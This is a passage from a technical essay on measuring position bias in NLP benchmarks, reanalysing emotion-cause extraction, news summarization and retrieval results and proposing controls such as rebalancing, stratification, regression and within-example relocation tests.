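For PAE on the original data, *t* is (0.684 − 0.543)/(1 − 0.543), or about 31%. If PAE had kept that 31% on the balanced set and guessed the rest correctly at the baseline's new rate of 24%, it would have scored 47.4.

The same calculation can be applied to two later models. *Bidirectional Hierarchical Attention Networks based on Document-level Context for Emotion Cause Extraction* (Hu, Lu and Zhao, 2021) introduced EF-BHA, which builds on the language model BERT and weighs the context before and after each candidate clause. *UECA-Prompt* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also used BERT, but turned the task into filling in blanks.

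| | F1, original | Implied *t* | Expected F1, balanced | Actual F1, balanced | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAE | 68.4 | 31% | 47.4 | 38.5 | 8.9 |
| PAE-DGL | 72.1 | 39% | 53.7 | 41.0 | 12.7 |
| RTHN | 76.2 | 48% | 60.3 | 54.5 | 5.9 |
| EF-BHA | 78.7 | 53% | 64.5 | 60.6 | 3.9 |
| UECA-Prompt | 84.4 | 66% | 74.0 | 65.6 | 8.4 |

Under this model, the loss of easy guesses explains 16 to 21 points of the drop for each of the 2020 paper's three networks. The remaining 6 to 13 points need another explanation, such as less training data, harder documents, or reading ability that works best when the cause is at position −1.

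The model also shows why "primarily" is hard to defend. Its formula attributes 48 of RTHN's original 76 points to the text and 28 to position, but it counts every cause that could be found either way as found from the text. Counting those causes as found from position instead would attribute 54 points to position and 22 to the text. Rebalancing can't settle which division is right, because a network that finds a cause at −1 gives the same answer whichever clue it used.

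EF-BHA lost 18 points on the balanced data, even though it has no explicit distance feature and Hu and colleagues call it position-insensitive. It could still have learned the position skew, because it receives the clauses in order and treats the context before a clause separately from the context after it. Its drop therefore isn't clear evidence that the balanced data are simply harder.

### The missing control

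Ding and Kejriwal must have retrained at least two of the networks on the balanced data, because the recall of those two fell by more than rebalancing alone could cause. Balancing the original position distribution would require 34.3% of the causes to change position. This is also the most recall that a network could lose if it wasn't retrained, and only if it found every cause at positions −1 and 0 and none anywhere else. PAE's recall fell by 37.2 points and PAE-DGL's by 36.9. RTHN's fell by 21.3, which is possible with or without retraining, but it would be odd to treat one network differently.

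So the networks in the balanced column had no strong skew to learn, but they also trained on 64% fewer causes. Hu and colleagues suspected that the smaller dataset affected EF-BHA, since a large BERT-based model may overfit so little data. A random sample of 779 causes with the original skew would separate the two effects, but Ding and Kejriwal report no such control.

Zheng and colleagues provide a rough substitute. They trained PAE-DGL and RTHN on a tenth of the original training data, about 190 documents. The balanced set allows about 680 for training, so a random sample of that size should give a score between the small-data score and the full-data score.

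| F1 | Full original data | Tenth of the training data | Balanced set | Loss from removing the skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAE-DGL | 72.1 | 66.2 | 41.0 | 25 to 31 points |
| RTHN | 76.2 | 62.5 | 54.5 | 8 to 22 points |

Lack of data explains at most 6 points of PAE-DGL's 31-point drop, but it could explain as many as 14 points of RTHN's 22-point drop. RTHN may therefore have depended even less on the skew than its drop suggests, which partly reverses the impression left by the 2020 paper.

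These ranges assume that training on less data lowers scores by about the same amount with and without the skew, which is doubtful. A network can learn to mark −1 from a couple of hundred documents, and that rule alone scores about 55. Learning to recognise a cause from its wording presumably takes many more examples, so a small training set should lower scores more when position is no longer a good clue. An evaluator could check this by training on half of the balanced set and testing on the same folds. If the score fell sharply, the networks probably still had too little data with the full balanced set and would have scored higher with a larger one.

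### An unexposed model as a control for difficulty

Rebalancing also changes which documents are in the test. The balanced set keeps most of the documents with unusual cause positions, which may be harder to understand, and discards most of the ordinary ones. A model that never trained on the benchmark hasn't learned its position distribution, so if that model also does worse on the balanced data, the documents themselves are probably harder.

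Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison possible for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, in *Enhancing Large Language Model with Decomposed Reasoning for Emotion Cause Pair Extraction*. They used the pair version of the task, where the model must also find the emotion clause. Their version of the rebalanced data has 780 pairs in 756 documents. They tried a plain prompt and a four-step prompt called DECC, in which GPT-3.5 names the emotions, locates their clauses, analyses the reasons and then lists the pairs. A third version adds four worked examples from the ordinary training data.

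| | F1, original pairs | F1, rebalanced pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTOS, fine-tuned | 72.0 | 34.1 | −53% |
| RankCP, fine-tuned | 73.6 | 41.2 | −44% |
| MTST, fine-tuned | 74.6 | 44.9 | −40% |
| ECPE-2D, fine-tuned | 68.9 | 41.7 | −39% |
| ECPE-MLL, fine-tuned | 74.5 | 45.6 | −39% |
| UECA-Prompt, fine-tuned | 74.7 | 49.4 | −34% |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 50.8 | 39.4 | −22% |
| GPT-3.5, DECC | 55.0 | 47.4 | −14% |
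| GPT-3.5, DECC with four examples | 70.0 | 61.4 | −12% |

The six fine-tuned models lost 34% to 53% of their F1, and GPT-3.5 lost 12% to 22%. If GPT-3.5's loss is a fair estimate of the added difficulty, difficulty explains between a quarter and two-thirds of the fine-tuned models' losses. The rest comes from removing both the position skew and most of the training data. GPT-3.5 wasn't trained on either dataset, so its score can't be used to separate those two effects.

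GPT-3.5 is only a rough control because it could have learned a preference for nearby causes from ordinary text. In that case, some of its loss would also come from position, and the estimate of difficulty would be too high. The four worked examples also expose it to the benchmark, but four documents can't teach it much about the distribution.

In Zheng and colleagues' results, rebalancing also lowered F1 for finding the emotion clause, the first half of the pair task. It fell from 85.6 to 66.5 for UTOS, from 84.4 to 64.1 for MTST, from 88.2 to 76.2 for UECA-Prompt and from 88.9 to 80.3 for ECPE-MLL. A preference for causes at −1 can't easily explain these drops, because rebalancing targets the distance from emotion to cause and should have little effect on finding emotions. Too little training data can explain them, and a model that misses the emotion also misses the pair.

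Missing labels may also contribute. The pair dataset merges the benchmark's 2,105 examples into 1,945 documents because some texts contain more than one annotated emotion. If the subsampling discarded one of those emotions and kept the other, a model that correctly finds both is marked wrong for the discarded one. This would lower the scores of both GPT-3.5 and the fine-tuned models.

### Problems with the comparison

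Some of the fine-tuned scores may come from a different experiment. Zheng and colleagues print the same 36 numbers for UTOS, ECPE-MLL, MTST and UECA-Prompt in two places, once as results on the rebalanced data and once as results of training on a tenth of the original data. One set must be a copying error. If the numbers come from the small-data experiment, four of the six fine-tuned losses in the table above, and the falls in scores for finding emotions, do not measure the effect of rebalancing.

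They more likely belong to the rebalanced data. That table also includes a variant of UECA-Prompt, missing from the small-data table, that scores 49.9, close to the standard version's 49.4. The single-task scores used earlier for PAE-DGL and RTHN differ between the two experiments, so this error doesn't affect them.

A rule applied during testing also complicates UECA-Prompt's 34% loss. Zheng and colleagues designed the model to work without position features, but when they tested pair extraction on the original data, they let it link only clauses at most two apart because this raised the score. About 96% of the benchmark's causes lie within that range, so the original score benefits from the skew through a rule the network never had to learn.

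The scoring rules also differ. The fine-tuned models had to name exactly the right clauses. For GPT-3.5, Wu and colleagues had five people judge each answer and counted it as correct if at least three agreed. This was reasonable, since a language model often paraphrases the cause instead of copying the clause. But lenient judging can make a percentage loss look smaller. If exact matching gave 30 on the original data and 20 on the rebalanced data, the loss would be 33%. If accepting paraphrases raised both scores by 20 points, the same 10-point drop would be a loss of only 20%.

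The judging could have a large effect. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MEKiT*, tested GPT-3.5 on pairs from English novels with the task's usual metrics and got an F1 of 16.5. Wu and colleagues got 40.7 on English data drawn mainly from novels. The judging is only one possible reason for the 24-point gap, because the prompts also differed. Mu and colleagues included one worked example, which lowered the score in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

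Human judges may also score distant causes differently from exact matching. In one of Wu and colleagues' English documents, two clauses report the same break-up, but only the one next to the emotion is labeled as the cause. They observe that annotators usually choose the nearer clause in such cases. Exact matching gives a model no credit for picking the other clause, but a judge can accept it as an equally good answer.

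The plain-prompt result looks the least reliable of the three. Its precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 proposed about 1.8 pairs per document on the original data and about 1 on the rebalanced data. The rebalanced documents come from the same collection and have nearly as many labelled pairs each, so the same prompt shouldn't produce only about half as many answers. Something else in the set-up probably changed too.

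The best GPT-3.5 result may rest on very few documents. Its precision of 50.00% and recall of 79.45% on the rebalanced data match 58 correct pairs out of 116 proposed and 73 true ones, which is about the size of one test fold. The 95% Wilson interval for that recall would run from 69% to 87%. With that much noise, a 12% loss can't be distinguished from a 14% loss, but the gap between GPT-3.5 and the fine-tuned models is probably too large to be chance.

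These problems make the size of Wu and colleagues' result unreliable, but they don't change its direction. GPT-3.5 lost 8 to 11 points after rebalancing, while the fine-tuned models lost 25 to 38. If lenient judging added equally to the scores before and after rebalancing, it would not affect these differences.

### Later models

More recent work has mostly moved to other data. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned several open models, but only on the English novels. The newest papers use conversations, where each speaker's turn counts as a clause. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generation or Judgement*, report that in three such datasets 87% to 94% of causes lie in the emotional turn itself or one of the four before it. When their fine-tuned Llama model was asked to list all the pairs in a conversation, its recall was 13 to 46 points lower for more distant causes. It did better when it judged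 one pair at a time, but still did worse on distant causes than on near ones.

These newer systems often use the skew directly, by considering only turns near the emotion. Feng and colleagues raised F1 on one dataset from 46.9 to 57.5 by having the model judge only candidates from the emotional turn and the four before it. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *Agent-Guided Evidence Acquisition for Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction*, consider only turns from five before the emotion to two after it, a window that contains over 98% of the causes. They nonetheless tell the model in the prompt that position alone is not enough to accept or reject a candidate.

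GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do on the rebalanced news data. Repeating the comparison would be cheap, since Wu and colleagues spent about $250 on GPT-3.5 for all their experiments. An evaluator could run a current model once on all 1,945 original documents and ask it for clause numbers, so that every model could be scored by exact matching. The evaluator could then use the scores at each position to calculate the result for any mixture of positions, without retraining or human judges.

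## Separate position from length, topic and difficulty

Scoring one model on natural examples sorted by answer position avoids the problems of retraining, but a low score at a rare position may not be caused by position. Examples with unusual answer positions tend to differ in other ways too. Their documents may be longer, cover other topics, contain more answers or have less reliable labels. Any of these differences could lower a model's score even if it did not use position.

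### Distant causes and documents with several pairs

Bao and colleagues' split of the emotion–cause pair data mixes position with the number of pairs in a document. Their near group has the single-pair documents whose clauses are at most one apart, and their remaining group has all the others, including every document with more than one pair. The table gives F1 in percent for some of the models they tested. Their own model, MGSAG, links clauses through keywords and direct connections without using the distance between them.

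| Model | Near | Remaining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-EC | 67.83 | 33.18 | 34.65 |
| IE-CNN | 76.66 | 34.84 | 41.82 |
| PairGCN | 72.46 | 33.55 | 38.91 |
| RankCP | 74.67 | 38.57 | 36.10 |
| ECPE-MLL | 76.73 | 39.88 | 36.85 |
| MGSAG | 77.30 | 43.01 | 34.29 |
| MGSAG without its two graphs | 72.64 | 32.69 | 39.95 |

These gaps of 34 to 42 points do not isolate the effect of distance, because the remaining group mixes near and distant pairs. It includes the 199 documents with more than one pair, which hold 421 of the 2,167 pairs. Only 314 pairs in the whole dataset have clauses two or more apart. Depending on how many of those 314 are in documents with several pairs, between 25% and 57% of the pairs in the remaining group are near ones.

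*Pair-Based Joint Encoding with Relational Graph Convolutional Networks for Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction* (2022) helps to untangle the two properties, because it splits the same dataset once by the number of pairs and once by distance. It compares RankCP with a new model, PBJE:

| Group | PBJE recall | RankCP recall | PBJE F1 | RankCP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with one pair | 80.00 | 81.23 | 79.21 | 76.33 |
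| Documents with two or more pairs | 45.29 | 51.46 | 58.84 | 58.02 |
| Pairs at most one clause apart | 81.26 | 83.38 | 80.97 | 80.30 |
| Pairs two or more clauses apart | 28.43 | 32.91 | 38.28 | 32.24 |

The number of pairs in a document clearly affects recall. PBJE's precision and recall imply that it marks about 1.1 pairs per document in documents that contain 2.1 on average, so it would miss almost half of them even if every pair it marked were correct. If PBJE found 80% of the pairs in single-pair documents and 45% of the pairs in the others, and distance made no difference, its recall would still be 20 to 35 points lower on Bao and colleagues' remaining group than on their near group.

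But the number of pairs can't explain the whole loss. If distance made no difference, PBJE's recall on distant pairs would be at least 45%, even if all of them were in documents with several pairs, but it was 28%. RankCP's would be at least 51%, but it was 33%. So distance, or something correlated with it, must account for at least 17 points of PBJE's loss and 19 of RankCP's. A small part of PBJE's loss is by design, because it only considers pairs up to three clauses apart, and 42 of the 314 distant pairs are further apart.

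Documents with several pairs may not be harder to understand. Wu and colleagues scored models on these documents separately. ECPE-MLL scored 56.9 on them and 74.5 on the full dataset, while GPT-3.5 with the four-step prompt and four examples scored 68.3 and 70.0. Lenient judging may have raised GPT-3.5's score, but most of the difference is more likely due to the fine-tuned models' training data, in which 90% of documents have exactly one pair.

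A model that can't use position would make a good control. If it showed the same gap, the remaining documents would have to be harder for some other reason. Inter-EC, which Bao and colleagues list among their "position-insensitive" baselines, has a gap about as large as the others', but its final filter receives the distance between the two clauses, as described in the paper that introduced it, *Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction* (Xia and Ding, 2019). MGSAG without its graphs is a better candidate because it has no distance feature. However, it reads the clauses in order and could learn to favour nearby causes, so its 40-point gap could reflect harder documents, that preference, or both.

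Comparing two models on the same documents gives firmer evidence than either model's gap between groups. Bao and colleagues added the language model BERT to MGSAG and to PairGCN, which relies heavily on position. The two models scored almost the same on the near group (82.1 and 82.2), but on the remaining group MGSAG scored 50.0 and PairGCN 40.1. Because both models were tested on the same documents, difficulty alone can't explain the 10-point difference. Some of MGSAG's lead may still come from marking more pairs per document. Scoring single-pair documents with distant causes separately would show whether it does.

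### Early and late news articles

News summarization has the same problem with different confounders. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the early, median and late sets that Xing and colleagues later recreated. Each set has 100 articles, ranked by where their best summary sentences appear. The table gives average ROUGE scores and, in brackets, each score as a share of the score for the best possible three-sentence extract. BanditSum and RNES are neural summarizers that select sentences.

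| | Early | Median | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible extract | 50.52 | 47.92 | 42.21 |
| First three sentences | 46.17 (91%) | 30.90 (64%) | 20.18 (48%) |
| BanditSum | 43.10 (85%) | 32.65 (68%) | 21.63 (51%) |
| RNES | 41.76 (83%) | 32.11 (67%) | 20.62 (49%) |

BanditSum loses half its score between the early and late sets, but the ceiling falls too. Even a perfect selector would score 8 points lower on the late articles, presumably because their human summaries share fewer words with the text. The simplest correction divides the model's score at position *k* by the ceiling at that position:

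$$\text{share}_k = \frac{a_k}{o_k}$$

If BanditSum had still reached 85% of the ceiling on the late set, it would have scored 36.0. The lower ceiling therefore explains about 7 points of its 21.5-point drop, leaving about 14 points unexplained.

Dividing by the ceiling treats a score of zero as the worst possible result, but random sentences from an article also share words with its summary. In Grenander and colleagues' validation data, taking the first three sentences of shuffled articles, which amounts to picking three at random, scored 22.8. A better measure subtracts the score of a random pick, $r_k$, from both numbers:

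$$\text{share above chance}_k = \frac{a_k - r_k}{o_k - r_k}$$

Grenander and colleagues don't report random scores for the three sets. If these were 23 for the early set and 18 for the late one, subtracting them from both BanditSum's score and the ceiling would make its share fall from 73% to 15%, instead of from 85% to 51%. An evaluator who publishes normalised scores should therefore measure the random score in every stratum as well as the ceiling.

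Neither version corrects for everything that differs between the sets. Because the ranking uses sentence numbers, articles in the late set must be long. If the best three sentences have an average position of 30, the article has at least 31 sentences. A long article gives the summarizer more wrong sentences to choose from. It also raises the ceiling slightly by chance, because an article with 60 sentences has about eight times as many possible triplets as one with 30. The sets also differ in topic. Grenander and colleagues took a quick look at the most frequent words and found that those in the early set tended to concern UK politics and those in the late set British football. A summarizer might be worse at football reports wherever their key sentences are.

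The labels may also be less reliable in the late set. When a summary paraphrases an article heavily, many triplets match it about equally well, and which one matches best depends on small accidents of wording. In a long article, a triplet chosen this way is likely to have a high average position. Some late articles may therefore have no real key sentences for a summarizer to find.

Xing and colleagues' results for their recreated sets include a summarizer without position information, which could have served as a control for length, topic and difficulty. But its scores look like an error, so they shouldn't be used to conclude that the late articles are slightly easier when position is ignored. It scored 16.1 on the early set, 16.9 on the median set and 18.6 on the late set, but 29.2 on the full test set. Its median-set score was therefore about 12 points below its full-test average, while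 every other system in the comparison was within 0.6 points.

The positions of BanditSum's selections are better evidence. Across the whole test set, 70% of the sentences it picks are among the article's first three, compared with 27% of the sentences in the best possible extracts. Harder articles might cause more mistakes, but it isn't obvious why they would make the model pick opening sentences more often.

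### Comparing positions among documents of similar length

In search, length is the most obvious confounder. An answer that starts 1,500 words into a document can only be in a long document, and models often handle long documents badly wherever the answer is. To separate the two effects, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who introduce PosIR in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, sort queries by the length of the correct document into four ranges of 512 tokens each, up to 2,048. Within each range, they divide each document into 20 equal parts and compare scores between the parts.

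This design depends on knowing exactly where each answer is. The pipeline requires that a document become less relevant when its answer passage is deleted, and that a language-model judge rate the full document at least 3 out of 4 for relevance. To find other documents that might answer the query, an embedding model retrieves the 1,000 closest candidates and two rerankers score them. The pipeline removes any that score higher than the intended document. One person then checked 500 English examples and found that 490 of the marked passages contained everything needed and nothing extra, seven were too short, and three were too long.

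The researchers tested ten embedding models. The table shows nDCG@10 (0 to 100) and the position sensitivity index (PSI) for four of them, along with the average of all ten. A higher PSI means the model is more sensitive to position.

| Model | nDCG@10, up to 512 tokens | nDCG@10, 1,537–2,048 tokens | PSI, up to 512 tokens | PSI, 1,537–2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | 61.3 | 32.0 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
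| KaLM-Embedding-12B | 74.0 | 27.7 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| inf-retriever-v1 | 74.7 | 54.7 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 70.5 | 16.3 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | 68.8 | 41.2 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Length alone lowers the average model's score by 28 points, so a comparison that mixed short and long documents could easily make a length problem look like a position problem. KaLM-Embedding-12B loses more with length than gte-multilingual-base does, but is only about half as sensitive to position in the longest documents. The paper links the steep losses of KaLM-Embedding-12B and NV-Embed-v2 to training mainly on short inputs. It finds no clear relationship between position sensitivity and model size, vector size, type of attention or the method for combining word vectors.

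The rise in average PSI from 0.18 to 0.41 is probably too large to be noise. Noise would account for only about 0.09 in the shortest range and 0.15 in the longest, under the assumptions used earlier for *PosIR*.

Most of the models do worse as the answer moves towards the end of the document, but NV-Embed-v2 does best on answers near the end. Questions about endings may be harder, but that alone can't explain the opposite trends, because all ten models searched for the same answers. At least some of the models must respond to position, or to something that correlates with position and affects the models differently.

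Zeng and colleagues also looked at 3,131 English documents of at least 1,024 tokens whose answers were all near the middle. They measured how much a small change to each word's vector would alter the match between query and document. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which favours early answers, the first words had by far the largest influence. For NV-Embed-v2, influence was low at the start and rose from the midpoint to the end. Because all the answers were near the middle, a difference in difficulty between questions with early answers and those with late ones can't have produced this contrast. The researchers rightly treat the contrast as a lead to follow up, since they didn't change the words and check whether the rankings changed.

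Grouping documents by length leaves several things uncontrolled. Documents of 1,540 and 2,040 tokens fall in the same group. A relative position of 90% means about token 230 in a 256-token document and about token 1,800 in a 2,000-token one, so the greater sensitivity in long documents could come from the answer's absolute distance from the start. The openings of web pages also differ in content from their endings, and the questions a language model writes about them probably differ too.

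### Adjusting for the other differences

The strongest remedy for sorted natural data is to match or stratify on the properties that the evaluator can measure. Let $a_{k,x}$ be the accuracy at position *k* among examples with property *x*, such as a length range or a number of pairs. Choosing one mixture of properties, with shares $r_x$, and applying it at every position gives

$$\tilde a_k = \sum_x r_x\,a_{k,x}$$

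Suppose a model finds 84% of near pairs and 44% of distant pairs in single-pair documents, and 56% of near pairs and 16% of distant pairs in other documents. The gap between near and distant pairs is 40 points in both kinds of document. But if 83% of near pairs and only 64% of distant pairs come from single-pair documents, the unadjusted overall gap is 45.3 points. Giving both distances the same mix of documents reduces the gap to 40 points.

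Asking about several positions in the same document is better still, because it keeps length and topic constant. Yu and colleagues did this with their Wikipedia queries, but their quality filter partly undid the matching. It kept 335,650 queries about beginnings and only 62,904 about middles, so the remaining middle queries are much more heavily selected and may be unusually clear. Keeping only articles whose three queries all passed the filter would restore the match between documents, but the queries would still differ.

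Only comparing versions of the same question removes the differences between questions. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) uses this design to separate length from position. It tests vision-language models on four versions of each question. The correct option keeps its letter while the lengths of the options change, so a preference for a letter can't explain differences between the versions.

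When matching would leave too few examples, the evaluator can compare the model with a ceiling or a human score in each stratum. For the ECE benchmark, people who haven't seen the labels could mark the causes in 69 documents from each of the six strata. If they also did worse at distant positions, the model's low score there would be less surprising. A human score reflects vague wording and doubtful labels, which a ceiling calculated from the labels does not. But people may find distant causes hard because they are distant, and dividing by the human score would then remove some of the effect the evaluator wants to measure. People and models can also struggle with different things. A long document may tire a person and exceed a model's input limit, and a single ratio can't correct for both.

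A regression can adjust for several properties at once. With $y_{mi} = 1$ if model *m* gets example *i* right, a suitable starting point is

$$\log\frac{P(y_{mi}=1)}{P(y_{mi}=0)} = \alpha_m + \beta_{m,k(i)} + \gamma\,\text{length}_i + \delta\,\text{pairs}_i$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the model's general ability and $\beta_{m,k(i)}$ is the effect of the example's answer position on that model. One position serves as the reference, with an effect of zero. To turn the result back into accuracies, the evaluator predicts every example's score as if its answer were at each position in turn, leaving its other properties alone, and averages the predictions.

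Differences in $\beta$ between models are more reliable than the individual values, because difficulty that affects all models equally cancels out. A model that never trained on the benchmark is a useful comparison for the same reason.

Two recent papers on multilingual models use stronger versions of this regression. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) gives every test item its own constant, which absorbs the item's difficulty, and adjusts its standard errors for repeated use of the same item. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) includes random effects for the problem template, the model and the language. Both can separate language from difficulty because the same problem appears in several languages. In sorted natural data, each example has only one answer position, so a separate constant for each example would absorb the effect of position along with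 everything else, and no statistical method could then recover it.

The regression above also assumes that a change of position has the same effect on the log-odds in short and long documents. PosIR's results suggest otherwise, so the evaluator should add a term that lets the effect of position vary with length. The regression also can't control for properties that nobody measured, and topic is hard to reduce to a few numbers. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids topic by using meaningless text. GPT-4o mini had to replace certain words according to a list of rules. The study varied the text length, word position and number of rules, and a program checked each of 642,430 replacements. This is a clean way to study position and length together, but a model's performance at replacing words may be a poor guide to how well it finds the cause of an emotion in a news story.

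Before trusting a matched comparison or a regression, the evaluator should check whether the strata overlap. A table of positions against document lengths is often enough. If no early article is as long as the late ones, matching is impossible and a regression has to extrapolate. With many properties, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict an example's stratum from its length, topic words and number of answers. If the classifier is nearly always right on new examples, the strata are too different to compare. This check doesn't adjust any scores, and strata that overlap on every measured property may still differ in others. If the evaluator drops the examples that have no counterpart, the result applies only to those that are left. In Grenander and colleagues' sets, those might be a few long political stories and a few football reports that open with the result.

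## Move the answer within the same example

When a benchmark has no comparable examples with answers in different positions, the evaluator can move the correct answer within each example and score the model again. This relocation test keeps the topic, the difficulty and nearly all the wording the same, so each example serves as its own control. The main drawback is that a text may no longer make sense after its sentences are rearranged.

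### The paired estimate

Let $s_i$ be the model's score on example *i* as published, $s'_i$ its score after the move, and $d_i = s_i - s'_i$. Miller gives a standard error for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of each question:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

If every answer is simply right or wrong, only the examples whose result changes contribute to the estimate. With *b* examples right only before the move and *c* right only after it,

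$$\bar d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model finds the cause in 150 of 200 documents before the move and in 120 after it. It finds the cause only before the move in 40 documents, and only after the move in 10. Its accuracy falls by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±6.6 points.

A model that samples its outputs at random will change some of them even if the answer stays in place, so the evaluator should run the original version twice to measure how often this happens. If each document has several rearranged versions, the evaluator should average their results within the document before calculating the standard error.

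### Swapping clauses in emotion cause extraction

Yan, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Position Bias Mitigation*, applied a test of this kind to the ECE benchmark. For each document, they took these steps:

1. They drew a number from a bell curve centred on −1 and rounded it to the nearest whole number. This gave the position where a model that relies on position would expect the cause.
2. They used an existing emotion cause model to find the clause with the lowest attention score, meaning the clause that the model linked least strongly to the emotion clause.
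3. They swapped the two clauses.
4. They scored models that had trained only on the original documents.

Running step 2 with each of four models produced four altered test sets, and the table gives the average F1 over them. MANN compares each clause with the emotion clause. KAG, the paper's own model, also looks for chains of commonsense facts that connect the two, such as arguments leading to fights and fights leading to anger.

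| Model | F1, original | F1, swapped | Reported relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAE-DGL | 72.4 | 49.6 | 31.5% |
| MANN | 77.1 | 48.5 | 29.3% |
| RTHN | 76.8 | 59.3 | 22.6% |
| KAG | 77.4 | 64.3 | 17.0% |

(MANN's figures don't fit together. A fall from 77.1 to 48.5 is 37%, and the reported 29.3% implies a starting score of about 68.6. The 77.1 may come from MANN's original paper and the 68.6 from a rerun.)

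PAE-DGL lost more than RTHN, as it did in Ding and Kejriwal's rebalancing experiment. The agreement is useful because two of the doubts about that experiment don't apply here. Nobody retrained the models, so a shortage of training data can't explain the losses, and the documents are the same before and after the answer moves.

The swap is less thorough than it sounds, though. Yan and colleagues give the bell curve a variance of 0.5445 and say they estimated it from the data. The actual variance of the cause positions is above 1, and 54.45% is the share of causes at −1, so they appear to have used that share as the variance by mistake. With that variance, the draw gives −1 about half the time, and −2 and 0 about 23% of the time each. The draw also ignores where the cause lies in the document, so it picks the true cause only about 35% of the time. When the cause is inside the emotion clause,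 the swap can't change the distance between them, because they move together.

The averages therefore mix documents in which the cause moved relative to the emotion with documents in which it didn't. The fall for causes that moved is probably larger than the table suggests. Reporting the two groups separately would show this, and the second group would also show how much the disruption alone lowers scores.

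That disruption can be serious. Swapping clauses 1 and 3 in the story of Fu Zhang and Jing Xia makes the story open with Fu Zhang driving "her" to the shops before anyone has mentioned a woman. The last two clauses then say that the pair had been a couple for some years and that she was very touched. A careful human reader might well pick their years together as the cause of her emotion.

### Reordering news articles

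Grenander and colleagues ran a broader experiment on news summaries. They trained the summarizer BanditSum on several versions of the CNN/DM articles and tested each model on every version. In one version the sentences were shuffled, in another they were reversed, and in a third each article began with a sentence from another article. The scores are average ROUGE on the validation set.

| Summarizer | Original | Shuffled | Reversed | Foreign sentence first |
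|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 32.7 | 22.8 | 17.9 | 27.7 |
| BanditSum, trained on original articles | 33.9 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 31.7 |
| BanditSum, trained on shuffled articles | 30.9 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| BanditSum, trained on reversed articles | 21.4 | 26.3 | 33.6 | 21.6 |

The normally trained model loses 13.1 points when the sentences are in reverse order. In an earlier study, *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018) found that training on shuffled articles hurt summarizers considerably on news but not on other kinds of text. They left open whether the missing position cue or the missing coherence caused the loss on news.

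Two rows of the table help to decide between these explanations. The model trained on reversed articles scores 33.6 on reversed articles, almost as high as the normal model scores on normal articles, so reversed articles still contain what a summarizer needs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have learned to take the last few sentences, which doesn't require a coherent article.

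The model trained on shuffled articles is more informative because it had no position preference to learn. Its score drops only 1.1 points from original to reversed articles. If incoherent text lowers the normal model's score by the same amount, position accounts for about 12 of the 13 points that the normal model loses. The effect of incoherence on the normal model could be somewhat larger, since a model trained only on scrambled articles may never have learned to use the connections between sentences.

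*Conditional Neural Generation using Sub-Aspect Functions for Extractive News Summarization* (2020) provides a third piece of evidence. It describes a summarizer with a control code that makes it favour sentences by importance, diversity or position. When the researchers shuffled the test articles, the summaries got much worse under the position setting and far less so under the other two. The network and the shuffled text were the same under all three settings, so damage to the text can't easily explain the difference.

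### Controls for damage to the text

For a single model, the evaluator needs a control version that disturbs the text about as much as the relocation does but leaves the answer in place. The total fall then splits into two parts:

$$\bar s_{\text{original}} - \bar s_{\text{moved}} = \underbrace{(\bar s_{\text{original}} - \bar s_{\text{control}})}_{\text{damage}} + \underbrace{(\bar s_{\text{control}} - \bar s_{\text{moved}})}_{\text{position}}$$

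If a model scores 75% on the original documents, 70% on the control and 60% after the move, damage accounts for 5 points of the drop and position for the other 10. Both parts are paired differences, so the earlier formula gives their standard errors.

The simplest control is to move a sentence that isn't the answer by the same distance. This may understate the damage caused by moving the answer, because separating an emotion from its cause breaks a closer connection than separating two background details.

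Inserting an irrelevant sentence disrupts the text less, since the original clauses stay in order. In the story of Fu Zhang and Jing Xia, the evaluator could add "The shops were busy that day" just after clause 3, moving the cause from −1 to −2. The control has the same sentence just before clause 3, so the cause stays at −1. Both versions have the same five clauses, and no pronoun loses its referent. But this method can only move the cause back a little, because too much filler would make the document strange.

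Grenander and colleagues ran a version of this test, without the matching control, by inserting a foreign sentence. This lowered the score of the normally trained BanditSum by 2.1 points and that of the first-three-sentences rule by 5.0. A model that followed position alone would have lost as much as the rule did, so BanditSum apparently skipped the inserted sentence much of the time.

The damage from reordering sentences depends on the task. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) shuffled the sentences in ten reading tests without retraining BERT. Its score fell by 4.6% on average, by only 1.3% on the first version of SQuAD, and by 15.6% on HotpotQA, which has long passages with distracting paragraphs. These losses include any effect of changing the answer's position, so the damage on SQuAD is probably very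 small.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found larger losses with a smaller BERT. Shuffling lowered F1 from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD 2.0, from 60.1 to 48.2 on NewsQA and from 58.7 to 38.7 on TriviaQA. They conclude that the models do not rely on simple cues like position, but the 20-point drop on TriviaQA could mean that the model does. It could also mean that shuffling separated answers from the sentences that explain them, since TriviaQA passages average about 750 words and this BERT processed at most 384 word pieces at a time.

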